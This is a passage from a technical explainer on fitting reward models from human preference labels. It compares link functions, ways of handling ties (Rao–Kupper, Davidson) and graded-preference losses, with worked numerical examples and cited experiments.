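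This robustness has drawbacks. The Cauchy pull peaks at 0.72 near a gap of 0.4 and then declines, so the loss is not convex, and training may settle in a local minimum. The Cauchy link also turns a 99% preference into a gap of 32 and a 99.9% preference into a gap of 318, compared with 4.6 and 6.9 under the logistic link. If the noise is logistic, a developer who picks the Cauchy link as a precaution will greatly overstate the best responses' lead.

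### When some labels are random

A less drastic change keeps the logistic curve and assumes that annotators answer at random a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the time:

$$P(A\succ B)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With the $\varepsilon=0.1$ that Christiano and colleagues used, the predicted preference never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

People sometimes confuse the mixture with label smoothing, which keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood but softens the label. The training targets become 0.95 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one, instead of 1 and 0. The table compares the two methods with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

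| | Bradley–Terry | Mixture | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of a contradicting label at a gap of 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 and 10% of labels are random | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Fitted gap when every label agrees | infinite | infinite | 2.9 |

The mixture corrects for noise already in the labels, whereas smoothing in effect adds more. In the middle row, random answers have lowered the observed preference from 95% to 91%. The mixture recovers the original reward gap, while smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing keeps the gap finite when all labels agree, but it barely reduces an outlier's influence.

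The mixture depends on the developer choosing $\varepsilon$ well. If the real share of random labels is lower than assumed, no finite reward difference can fit clear preferences above the ceiling. The model also applies the same $\varepsilon$ to every pair, although people may be more likely to guess when a prompt is difficult.

### When one side always wins

Without smoothing, unanimous labels can push fitted scores apart without limit under all of these links, because the curves reach their upper limits only at an infinite gap. In 1957 Lester Ford found the exact condition for Bradley–Terry scores to be finite, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains it in detail. All the scores are finite unless the responses can be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. In that case, the likelihood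 keeps rising as the two groups' scores move apart.

A pair with a single label is the simplest case, and repeated labels may not help much. If the true gap is 5 and the noise is logistic, there is a 51% chance that 100 annotators all agree. Labels on other pairs can still limit the learned gap, but how much depends on the network and the length of training.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the fitted gap comes from the language model's own probabilities. An infinite gap means that the model never produces the rejected response, however strong the KL penalty was meant to be. Sun and colleagues credit this objection to Azar and colleagues (2023), who replied by fitting the gaps with a squared error. For a gap $\Delta$ measured in units set by the strength of the KL penalty, their loss for one label is $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response, the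 average loss is

$$p\,(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2+(1-p)\,(\Delta+\tfrac12)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\Delta=p-\tfrac12$. The 73% preference between the egg responses gives a gap of 0.23, and a unanimous preference gives 0.5.

The gap is now always finite, but only because value is measured in preference probability. Preferences of 95% and 99.9% give nearly equal gaps of 0.45 and 0.499, while under Bradley–Terry the second gap is more than twice the first. When all pairs are equally common, the scores are a rescaled Borda count, which is a sensible choice for maximising how often a response wins but does not recover how much better the response is.

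### Simulations with outliers and Cauchy noise

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) measured how much several kinds of label corruption hurt training. Each simulated prompt had four candidate responses, whose true rewards came from a fixed network. Wang either added noise to the rewards before deriving the labels or flipped a share of the labels, then trained small networks for 80 passes through the data. The table shows the average probability that a trained network gave to the candidate with the highest true reward; random guessing would score 0.25. Standard DPO, here without a reference model, used ordinary winner-and-loser labels.

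| Corruption, from light to heavy | DPO, light | DPO, medium | DPO, heavy | Anchored, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with 5%, 10% or 20% outliers | 0.636 | 0.444 | 0.418 | 0.675 |
| Cauchy noise of scale 0.3, 0.5 or 1 | 0.671 | 0.543 | 0.508 | 0.714 |
| 5%, 10% or 20% of labels flipped | 0.707 | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.702 |

The last column shows Wang's own method, which trains the network relative to a reference network, the anchor. It holds up much better, but Wang had briefly trained the anchor on clean data, so the method had information that standard DPO lacked. Both methods use a logistic curve, so the experiment shows that outliers can seriously harm a logistic fit, but it does not show whether a Cauchy link would have prevented the harm.

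A high share of wrong labels is not enough to cause that harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a run in which Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet results still scaled the same way, with a slightly looser fit. Most of the wrong labels under that noise are on close pairs, where a mistake carries little information about the scores. Wang's flips affected clear and close pairs alike. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that it matters which labels are wrong as well as how many.

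### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If they are right, the choice of link is unimportant. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks every pair of responses the same way as the true reward. They assume only that annotators are more likely to be right when the difference in true reward is larger, which holds for all three links.

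Their guarantee starts from a model that already agrees with at least a fraction $1-\delta\varepsilon$ of the labels, where $\varepsilon$ is an error tolerance below 0.15 and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The required agreement is therefore always above 85%. In the first section, the agreement rate between InstructGPT's annotators implied that the majority choice would match a single label about 84% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority choice would miss the threshold on similar data.

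The same paper reports more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two data sets. An existing reward model simulated the annotator, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The runs compared Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward. The classifier did better when many labels were wrong, and Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were. However, the simulated annotator always followed a logistic curve, so no run tested what happens when the link function is wrong. The paper also scored each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses, which depends only on how the model ranks them.

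If all pairs are equally common and the link is the same for every pair, Bradley–Terry still ranks responses in the correct order, even if the noise is Cauchy. A better response is more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher average win rate and Bradley–Terry ranks it higher.

Sparse comparisons remove that protection. Suppose four responses have true values A = 10, B = 9, D = 5 and C = 0, with Cauchy noise of unit scale. Annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. These comparisons form no loop, so Bradley–Terry fits all three preference probabilities exactly. It places A 3.4 above C, B 2.5 above D, and D 2.7 above C. B therefore ends up 5.2 above C and 1.8 above A, which is the wrong order. With heavy-tailed noise, Bradley–Terry shrinks the single large gap between A and C more than the two smaller gaps between B and C. Gaussian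 noise can cause the opposite error, favouring a response that was preferred in a direct comparison with a much worse one.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the spacing between rewards as well as their order, so getting the order right is not enough. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) limits how far the language model may move from its starting point and looks for the model with the highest average reward within that limit. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant then doesn't change which model is best, but a nonlinear distortion can.

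### Leaving the link unknown

A developer can instead estimate the link function together with the rewards. Economists call this a single-index model because the preference probability depends on the two responses only through one number, the reward gap. The curve relating the gap to the probability can have any increasing shape.

Preference data can reveal the spacing of rewards even when the link function is unknown, because reward gaps add. Suppose 92% of annotators prefer A to B and 92% prefer B to C. Under any link function, those two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If 96% prefer A to C, then doubling the gap raises the preference from 92% to 96%. Under Bradley–Terry, it would rise to 99%. Enough overlapping comparisons determine the whole link function, up to the choice of unit for reward.

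Kallus turns this idea into three training methods. The first alternates between sorting the pairs by their current predicted gap to fit the best non-decreasing curve to the labels, and adjusting the language model using that curve as the link. The second estimates a smooth curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps. The third compares pairs with each other instead of estimating the curve. If annotators chose the first response in pair A and the second response in pair B, the predicted gap should be larger for pair A.

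To test them, Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons among ten actions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The link was the average of two steep logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by up to 1.5. At the largest shift, a reward gap of 1 gives only a 56% preference, but a gap of 2 gives 94%. DPO did well when the shift was zero and got worse as it grew. The smooth-curve method had the highest reward throughout, and the alternating method was steady but less accurate. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, 5,000 prompts and a reward model in place of annotators gave similar results, except that the pair-against-pair method was the most stable. These experiments show that a wrong link can hurt performance, but they provide little evidence about heavy-tailed judgments because the link tested was flat in the middle with thin tails.

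The freedom has a price:

- Every pair must share the same unknown link. This rules out the varying sensitivity that Xing proposed, and a link that is steeper on easy prompts than on hard ones.
- The data need overlapping comparisons among at least three responses, or a model that links prompts closely enough to replace them. Two unrelated responses per prompt give no gaps to add.
- Learning can be much slower. For one class of flexible models, Kallus's error bounds imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with the smooth-curve method and about 4,000 times as much with an idealised version of the pair-against-pair method. These are worst-case bounds.
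- The smooth-curve method cannot tell a reward from its negative, so it needs a separate check that higher scores go with winning.

Kallus also considers letting each pair of responses have its own link function, as long as equally good responses are each preferred half the time. With flexible models, we can then generally learn from the labels only which response is better, not by how much.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses only which side the majority prefers. The algorithm makes a small random change to the language model's weights, collects responses from the old and new versions, and asks annotators which batch is better. If the new version wins a majority of the votes, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The link function must be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero, but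 the algorithm never uses its formula. Zhang and Ying prove that, with enough votes and steps, the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes no longer improve the average reward. The model at that point need not be the best possible one.

A majority vote can also favor the worse version of a model. Suppose the old version's responses are always worth 0, while the new version's are worth 3 on 60% of tries and −10 on the rest. The new version is worse by 2.2 on average, yet with a logistic link it wins 57% of single comparisons. Judging the average quality of larger batches reduces the problem, and the smallest difference the votes can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the batch size. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be poor at averaging over a large batch. The method also needs fresh judgments at every step, so it cannot learn from an existing data set,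 and its error bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.

### How heavy the tails really are

Very little direct evidence shows how often annotators make large mistakes when they compare chatbot responses. The available evidence comes from other tasks or from simulations. Sun and colleagues, citing work on chess ratings, mention that the logistic curve fits better than the Gaussian. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which describes a toolbox for tuning robots to people's preferences, also reports that the logistic worked better and attributes this to its heavier tails, but gives no figures.

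Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the reverse on six standard data sets, including house prices and the strength of concrete. The Gaussian link had the lower error on all six. With one type of model, its error on the concrete data was 38, compared with 269 for the other link. But the comparisons came from measured quantities rather than human judgments. The error measure also counted a wrong unit as a mistake, so the result does not isolate the effect of the tail's shape. The researchers suggest that a Cauchy link could make learning more robust, but they did not test this.

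A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. At a gap of 5 in the first table, 100 labels should include about seven contradictions if the noise is Cauchy, and one or none if it is logistic or Gaussian. But it is hard to establish that the gap is 5 without assuming a link function. The experimenter would have to build the gap from a chain of close comparisons, where the three curves nearly coincide, and collect many labels at each step. The labels would also need annotator identifiers, because without them a 7% minority with different tastes would look the same as a heavy tail.

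## Handling ties

When two responses are nearly equal, the annotator may have no preference to record. Bradley–Terry gives a tie zero probability, so a developer has to decide what to do with tied pairs before training. The table lists four options and what each adds to the loss for a tied pair whose fitted gap is $\Delta$.

| Treatment | Loss for the tied pair |
|---|---|
| Force the annotator to choose | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ or $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, depending on the choice |
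| Drop the pair | none |
| Count half a win for each side | $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
| Model the tie | $-\log P(\text{tie})$ |

Many data sets force annotators to choose by offering no tie option. Others drop the ties. HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out pairs that annotators called indistinguishable, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each option. The fourth approach treats a tie as its own outcome, which requires a likelihood with three outcomes.

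### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed the first of these models in 1967. An annotator perceives the true gap plus some logistic noise, as in Bradley–Terry, but can't detect a difference smaller than a threshold, $\log\theta$. Response A wins if the perceived gap is above $\log\theta$, B wins if it is below $-\log\theta$, and anything in between is a tie:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ A).$$

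When $\theta=1$, the model allows no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is one third at $\theta=2$ and two thirds at $\theta=5$.

Davidson, in 1970, started from a rule about choices instead of a theory of perception. The rule, Luce's choice axiom, requires the odds of A over B to equal the ratio of their strengths, $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, whatever other answers are on offer. Adding a tie button should therefore leave the odds unchanged among the people who still pick a side. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

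$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\nu\sqrt{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ A)}.$$

Here equally good responses tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$.

The difference that matters for training is in the decided pairs. With $\Delta=r_A-r_B$, the odds of A over B among them are

$$\text{Davidson: } e^{\Delta},\qquad \text{Rao–Kupper: } e^{\Delta}\,\frac{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}{\theta+e^{\Delta}}.$$

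The extra factor in the Rao–Kupper odds is above 1 whenever A is better, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker response's wins into ties. At a gap of 1 with $\theta=2$, 21% of A's wins become ties, compared with 42% of B's.

The models also predict different tie rates for very unequal responses. With $\theta=2$ and $\nu=1$, both predict that equal responses tie a third of the time. At a reward gap of 5, Rao–Kupper predicts 1% ties and Davidson 7.5%. A developer choosing between them should look at how often people call a tie when one response is clearly better.

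### What each treatment does to the gap

Suppose that judgments follow Rao–Kupper, but the developer forces a choice and annotators settle their ties by flipping a coin. Response A then wins with probability $P(A\succ B)+\tfrac12P(\text{tie})$. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, this equals $\tfrac12\big(1+P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)\big)$. Bradley–Terry fits the log-odds of that number, so the fitted gap $\hat\Delta$ satisfies

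$$e^{\hat\Delta}=\frac{1+P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)}{1-P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ A)}=e^{\Delta}\,\frac{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{\Delta}}{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{\Delta}}.$$

For a positive gap, the last fraction is below 1, and it falls towards $2\theta/(1+\theta^2)$ as the gap grows. The fitted gap is therefore too small, by at most $\log\big((1+\theta^2)/2\theta\big)$. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derived this bias and its bound in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. The bound is 0.22 at $\theta=2$ and 0.96 at $\theta=5$.

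The next table gives the Bradley–Terry gap for a pair whose true gap is 1.

| How ties arise | Share of ties | Ties forced into coin flips | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=2$ | 27% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta=5$ | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| Davidson, $\nu=1$ | 31% | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, $\nu=4$ | 64% | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Half wins give the same fitted gaps as coin flips, since half a win is the average result of a flip. The estimates from half wins have lower sampling variance, by about a third in the first row.

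If ties follow Davidson's model, dropping them leaves the estimated gap between two responses undistorted, but counting them as half wins shrinks it. If they follow Rao–Kupper, dropping them inflates the gap and counting them as half wins shrinks it. The distortion is also uneven. With $\theta=5$, half wins shrink very small gaps by 44%, but a gap of 10 by only 10%. Rescaling the scores can't correct this, which matters because the KL-penalised objective depends on their spacing. Under Davidson, the shrinkage from half wins grows without limit as the true gap grows. A true gap of 10 with $\nu=1$ comes out as 5.7, because at large gaps ties far outnumber wins for the worse response, and half of them count in its favour.

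The order of the responses is more reliable than the gaps between their scores. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, notes that when comparisons are balanced, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Bradley–Terry also gives that ranking if each tie counts as half a win for each item. With sparse comparisons, uneven shrinkage can reverse the order, as it did under Cauchy noise.

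Dropping ties also discards information, though not much for close pairs. If the labels follow Davidson's model with a known $\nu=1$, keeping the ties improves the estimate of a gap of 1 as much as collecting 8% more labels would. For a gap of 3, keeping them helps as much as collecting 80% more labels, because a tie is then good evidence that the gap is not much larger.

### Forced choices may not be coin flips

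Liu, Ge and Zhu assume the coin flip without testing it. Rao and Kupper's account suggests instead that an annotator below the threshold may still have a faint impression that A is better, and may follow it when forced to choose. If so, A wins whenever the gap plus the noise is positive, which has probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so forcing a choice recovers the true gap of 1 for any $\theta$. In this case the forced choices contain information, and replacing them with half wins would introduce the bias that the formula describes.

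Annotators may instead settle ties by something irrelevant, such as length, which is worse than choosing at random. If two responses are equally good and $\theta=5$, two thirds of judgments are ties. If 80% of those ties go to the longer response, it wins 70% of all comparisons, and Bradley–Terry scores it 0.85 higher. If the shorter response is actually better by 1 and ties are split the same way, it wins only 47% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it below the longer one. With random tie-breaking, the shorter response would still score higher, but by 0.58 instead of 1.

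Breaking ties by position is less harmful. If annotators choose the left-hand response in a tie and the software places the responses at random, the result is the same as a coin flip, because the reward model's input doesn't include the layout. This no longer holds if, say, the newer model's answer always appears on the left.

A developer can test whether forced choices on ties are random, reflect a faint preference, or follow an irrelevant feature such as length. Annotators first give a three-way judgment and then, for ties only, say which response they would pick if they had to choose. With 1,000 tied pairs and independent labels, the share of picks going to the longer response has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so even a 55% share would be clear evidence that the choices aren't random. A second annotator should agree with the first about half the time if the choices are random,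 and more often if both follow a faint preference or the same irrelevant feature. Looking at pairs whose responses are similar in length helps to separate the last two explanations.

### What a tie means in chatbot votes

Most of the evidence on ties that people declared themselves comes from Arena. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 variants of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, both tie models missed the tie outcomes by more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary by pair, as a sum of contributions from the two chatbots, cut the error by two orders of magnitude. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the version used for the main ranking has 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in total,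 and the data contain only 3,455 distinct pairs. The models' rankings were highly correlated, and the top places hardly changed.

Both tie models predict more ties between chatbots of similar strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports this pattern among Arena pairs with at least 200 decided votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% where the winning margin was small. The treatment of ties made little practical difference there, because separating two close chatbots would still take thousands of votes whether the analysis dropped ties, split them or counted them all against one side.

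Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that how close two chatbots' ratings were made almost no difference to how likely a draw was. They went through three sets of arena votes in order, 160,000 in all, and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the update after a draw improved prediction accuracy by a relative 1.1% for Bradley–Terry ratings and 3.0% for Elo, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

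The two analyses may differ in what they count as a draw. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' data, far above the 11.4% median. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 18.7% of arena votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", so counting both as draws would give about 36%. There is no obvious reason for "both are bad" votes to be most common between evenly matched chatbots.

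The rating experiment does not imply that reward models should ignore ties, because reward models score responses rather than chatbots. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, the tie is poor evidence that the chatbots are equally good overall, but excellent evidence that those two responses are equally good. However, the finding about easy prompts suggests that the tie parameter in the tie models should depend on the prompt.

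### Training on ties that models labelled

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally higher-scoring version as the winner, worsened results at nearly every distance from the starting model. Adding them with either tie model maintained performance and kept the trained model closer to the starting model.

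With the weakest KL penalty, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs produced reward gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2 on 3,980 new tied pairs from the Chinese–English task. It therefore strongly preferred one of two near-equal translations, but in no consistent direction. The standard deviation was 1.3 with Rao–Kupper and 2.0 with Davidson. Dropping ties from the training data thus let the model assign very different rewards to near-equal responses. No person judged any of the pairs to be tied, so the experiment can't show which tie model describes human ties better.

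Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two large language models to mark ties in HH-RLHF, a set of more than 160,000 human comparisons with no tie option. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs and Qwen2 marked 3,553. As the share of these ties in the training data rose, a Rao–Kupper version of DPO beat the ordinary version more often, as judged by the same two models. The tie labels are doubtful, though, because the two counts differ fourfold. Both counts are also low for the $\theta=5$ used in training, which implies that even a pair whose rewards differ by 3 would tie 19% of the time.

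The same paper proposes a correction for data without ties. With $\theta=5$, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53% to 60%. But as described, it subtracts the bias from the network's gap before computing the loss. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap that enters the loss, and the network can fit the labels with a smaller gap of its own. With unlimited data, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.33, compared with 0.58 without the correction. The improvement in accuracy probably has some other cause.

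### Training on ties that people labelled

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each kind of label. In UltraFeedback, equal GPT-4 scores counted as ties, while in the Arena votes, visitors declared the ties. Their method, also called TODO, is DPO with a Rao–Kupper likelihood and $\theta=1.65$. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
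|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties from GPT-4 scores | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Arena, 17% ties from human votes | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties derived from GPT-4 scores lowered accuracy for both methods. Adding ties labelled by humans lowered it for DPO but raised it for TODO. TODO's gain is encouraging for modelling ties, but the best result with human ties is only one point higher than plain DPO without ties. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the Arena test set had 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback one did.

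Other human tie labels come from video generation. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, with the option to call a tie. They trained the same 2-billion-parameter network once with Bradley–Terry and once with Rao–Kupper at $\theta=5$. On validation pairs, the Bradley–Terry version gave many tied videos sizeable score gaps. The Rao–Kupper version kept the gaps for ties near zero and still separated the clear wins. This matches what Chen and colleagues saw with artificial ties.

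A tie model does not stop the gaps on easy pairs from growing. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same likelihood on data that included 12,000 pairs that each matched a real video with a generated one. They report that the loss kept widening the gaps on these easy pairs, and that the network learned superficial artefacts instead of the finer differences between generated videos. They then capped the gap on easy pairs at a running average of the gaps on hard ones.

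*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a win for each video. Annotators marked single videos as pass or fail, and the training set paired passing videos as ties. This was meant to stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos very high scores, which a video generator could learn to exploit. Nobody compared the paired videos with each other, so these are not ties in the usual sense, and two videos that both pass can still differ in quality.

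Lian and colleagues did not treat two failures as a tie, because one video can be much more deformed than the other. The same problem arises with "both are bad" votes on Arena. These voters reject both answers without judging them equally bad, so counting a vote as half a win for each answer would bring the answers' scores closer together, even though they may belong far apart.

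## Using comparisons that say how much better

A tie indicates that a difference is small. For many data sets, annotators also rate how large each difference is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators picked the better of two responses and then marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators three grades in each direction. Under their rubric, a minor difference in formatting made a response "slightly better", while a correct answer was "much better" than an incorrect one.

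The grades are informative. On new pairs, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with the annotator on 81% of pairs labeled "significantly better", 68% of those labeled "better", 61% of "slightly better" and 55% of "negligibly better". Developers who use the grades have usually adjusted the Bradley–Terry loss in one of three ways.

### A margin, a weight or a soft label

As before, $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

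| Adjustment | Loss for one label | Typical values, strongest grade first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight | $-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $w$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-t\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $t$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin comes from *Llama 2* and the weight from Wang and colleagues. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a soft label and reports that it worked better than the margin, but gives no figures. The soft-label values in the table are an illustration from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

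The slope of the loss for a soft label is $\sigma(\Delta)-t$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals $t$. Each label therefore sets a target gap of $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, or about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 for the four values of $t$. Label smoothing, described in the section on link functions, is the same loss with the same $t$ for every grade.

Weighting a label by its grade changes how much the label counts in the loss but doesn't specify how large the reward gap should be. If the labels for A have total weight $W_A$ and those for B have total weight $W_B$, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\Delta=\log(W_A/W_B)$. Suppose one annotator calls A much better and another calls B slightly better, and their labels get weights of 3 and 1. The fitted gap is then $\log 3\approx 1.1$, so the model predicts that 75% of people prefer A, although the two annotators were evenly split. When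 all the labels agree, the best gap is infinite whatever the grade.

It is tempting to read the margin as a target too, but a single label's loss keeps falling after the gap passes $m$. The push on the gap is $1-\sigma(\Delta-m)$, which is still 0.5 when the gap equals the margin. Opposing labels are what stop it. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A and every label has margin $m$, the pushes balance when

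$$p\,\sigma(m-\Delta)=(1-p)\,\sigma(m+\Delta).$$

For the egg responses, where $p=0.73$, the gap is 1.0 without a margin and 3.5 with a margin of 3. The next table compares the losses.

| | One "much better" label | 73% prefer A, all grades "much better" | "A much better" and "B slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | infinite | 1.0 | 0 |
| Margin | infinite | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight | infinite | 1.0 | 1.1 |
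| Soft label | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With one label per pair, a weight only changes how much each pair counts when fitting one pair better makes the network fit another worse. Wang and colleagues compare weighting to sampling the strongly graded pairs more often. It therefore amounts to changing the pair-sampling distribution, which matters when Bradley–Terry is wrong. In the tax example, the slip in C is obvious next to B, so suppose annotators give every B–C label the top grade and all other labels the lowest. A weight of 3 for the top grade and 1 for the lowest then widens B's mistaken lead over A from 0.15 to 0.35.

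Wang and colleagues also argue that weighting protects against labelling errors, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences. That seems right for slight preferences, but a mistaken "much better" label can now pull with a force of up to 3 instead of 1.

The researchers compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each and testing it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. Plain Bradley–Terry and the version with a margin both scored 91.5%, and the weighted version scored 92.7%. When the researchers started from a model already trained on ratings of single responses, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively. The weighted version scored highest both times, but a score near 92% on that many pairs has a standard error of at least half a point, and the researchers chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores. Lambert notes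 that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

Some developers use margins without asking annotators for grades. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, calculates the margin from how much better the network predicts the chosen text than the rejected one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also calculates preference strength, and reports only minor gains from margins alone on strongly preferred pairs, where the differences were already large. Calculated margins may help training, but they add no information about how strongly people felt.

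### Grades as bands of a perceived gap

None of the three adjustments began as a model of how people choose grades. The Rao–Kupper tie model suggests one, because adding more thresholds to the annotator's noisy perception of the gap gives more grades. If a grade covers the band of perceived gaps from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B, regardless of which one won. Statisticians call this the ordered logit. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models and learn the thresholds together with the scores.

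With thresholds of ±0.3, ±1.2 and ±2.5 and a true gap of 1, the probability of a tie is $\sigma(-0.7)-\sigma(-1.3)=0.332-0.214=0.118$. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its probability is $1-\sigma(1.5)=0.182$.

| Label | Band | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −2.5 | 0.03 |
| B better | −2.5 to −1.2 | 0.07 |
| B slightly better | −1.2 to −0.3 | 0.11 |
| Tie | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.12 |
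| A slightly better | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.22 |
| A better | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.27 |
| A much better | above 2.5 | 0.18 |

The ordered logit also shows what the margin does. The top grade's probability equals $\sigma(\Delta-2.5)$, so its loss is exactly a margin loss with $m=2.5$. For a lower grade, a margin set at the bottom of the band gives the probability of that grade *or any higher one*, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The ordered logit includes the band's upper threshold, so the loss for a single "slightly better" label is lowest in the middle of its band, at a gap of 0.75, and the loss for a single "better" label is lowest at 1.85. Only a "much better" label still pushes the gap up without limit.

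If people grade this way, we can calculate what the other losses would learn from their labels. For the table, we assume many labels per pair, drop the ties, and use the three strongest values from the earlier table for "much better", "better" and "slightly better". The weight has only three values, so we use all of them.

| True gap | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
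| 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

Plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores the grade, comes closest to the true spacing. The soft label compresses large gaps because even unanimous top grades average only 0.95. The margin nearly triples the smallest gap but increases the largest by only about half.

Grades help by reducing the number of labels needed. When the thresholds are known, one graded label gives as much information as 1.6 forced choices if the gap between the responses is 1, and as much as 5.5 if the gap is 3. The advantage is larger at the wider gap because a forced choice between very unequal responses nearly always goes the same way, while the grade still varies with the size of the gap.

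### Learning the thresholds

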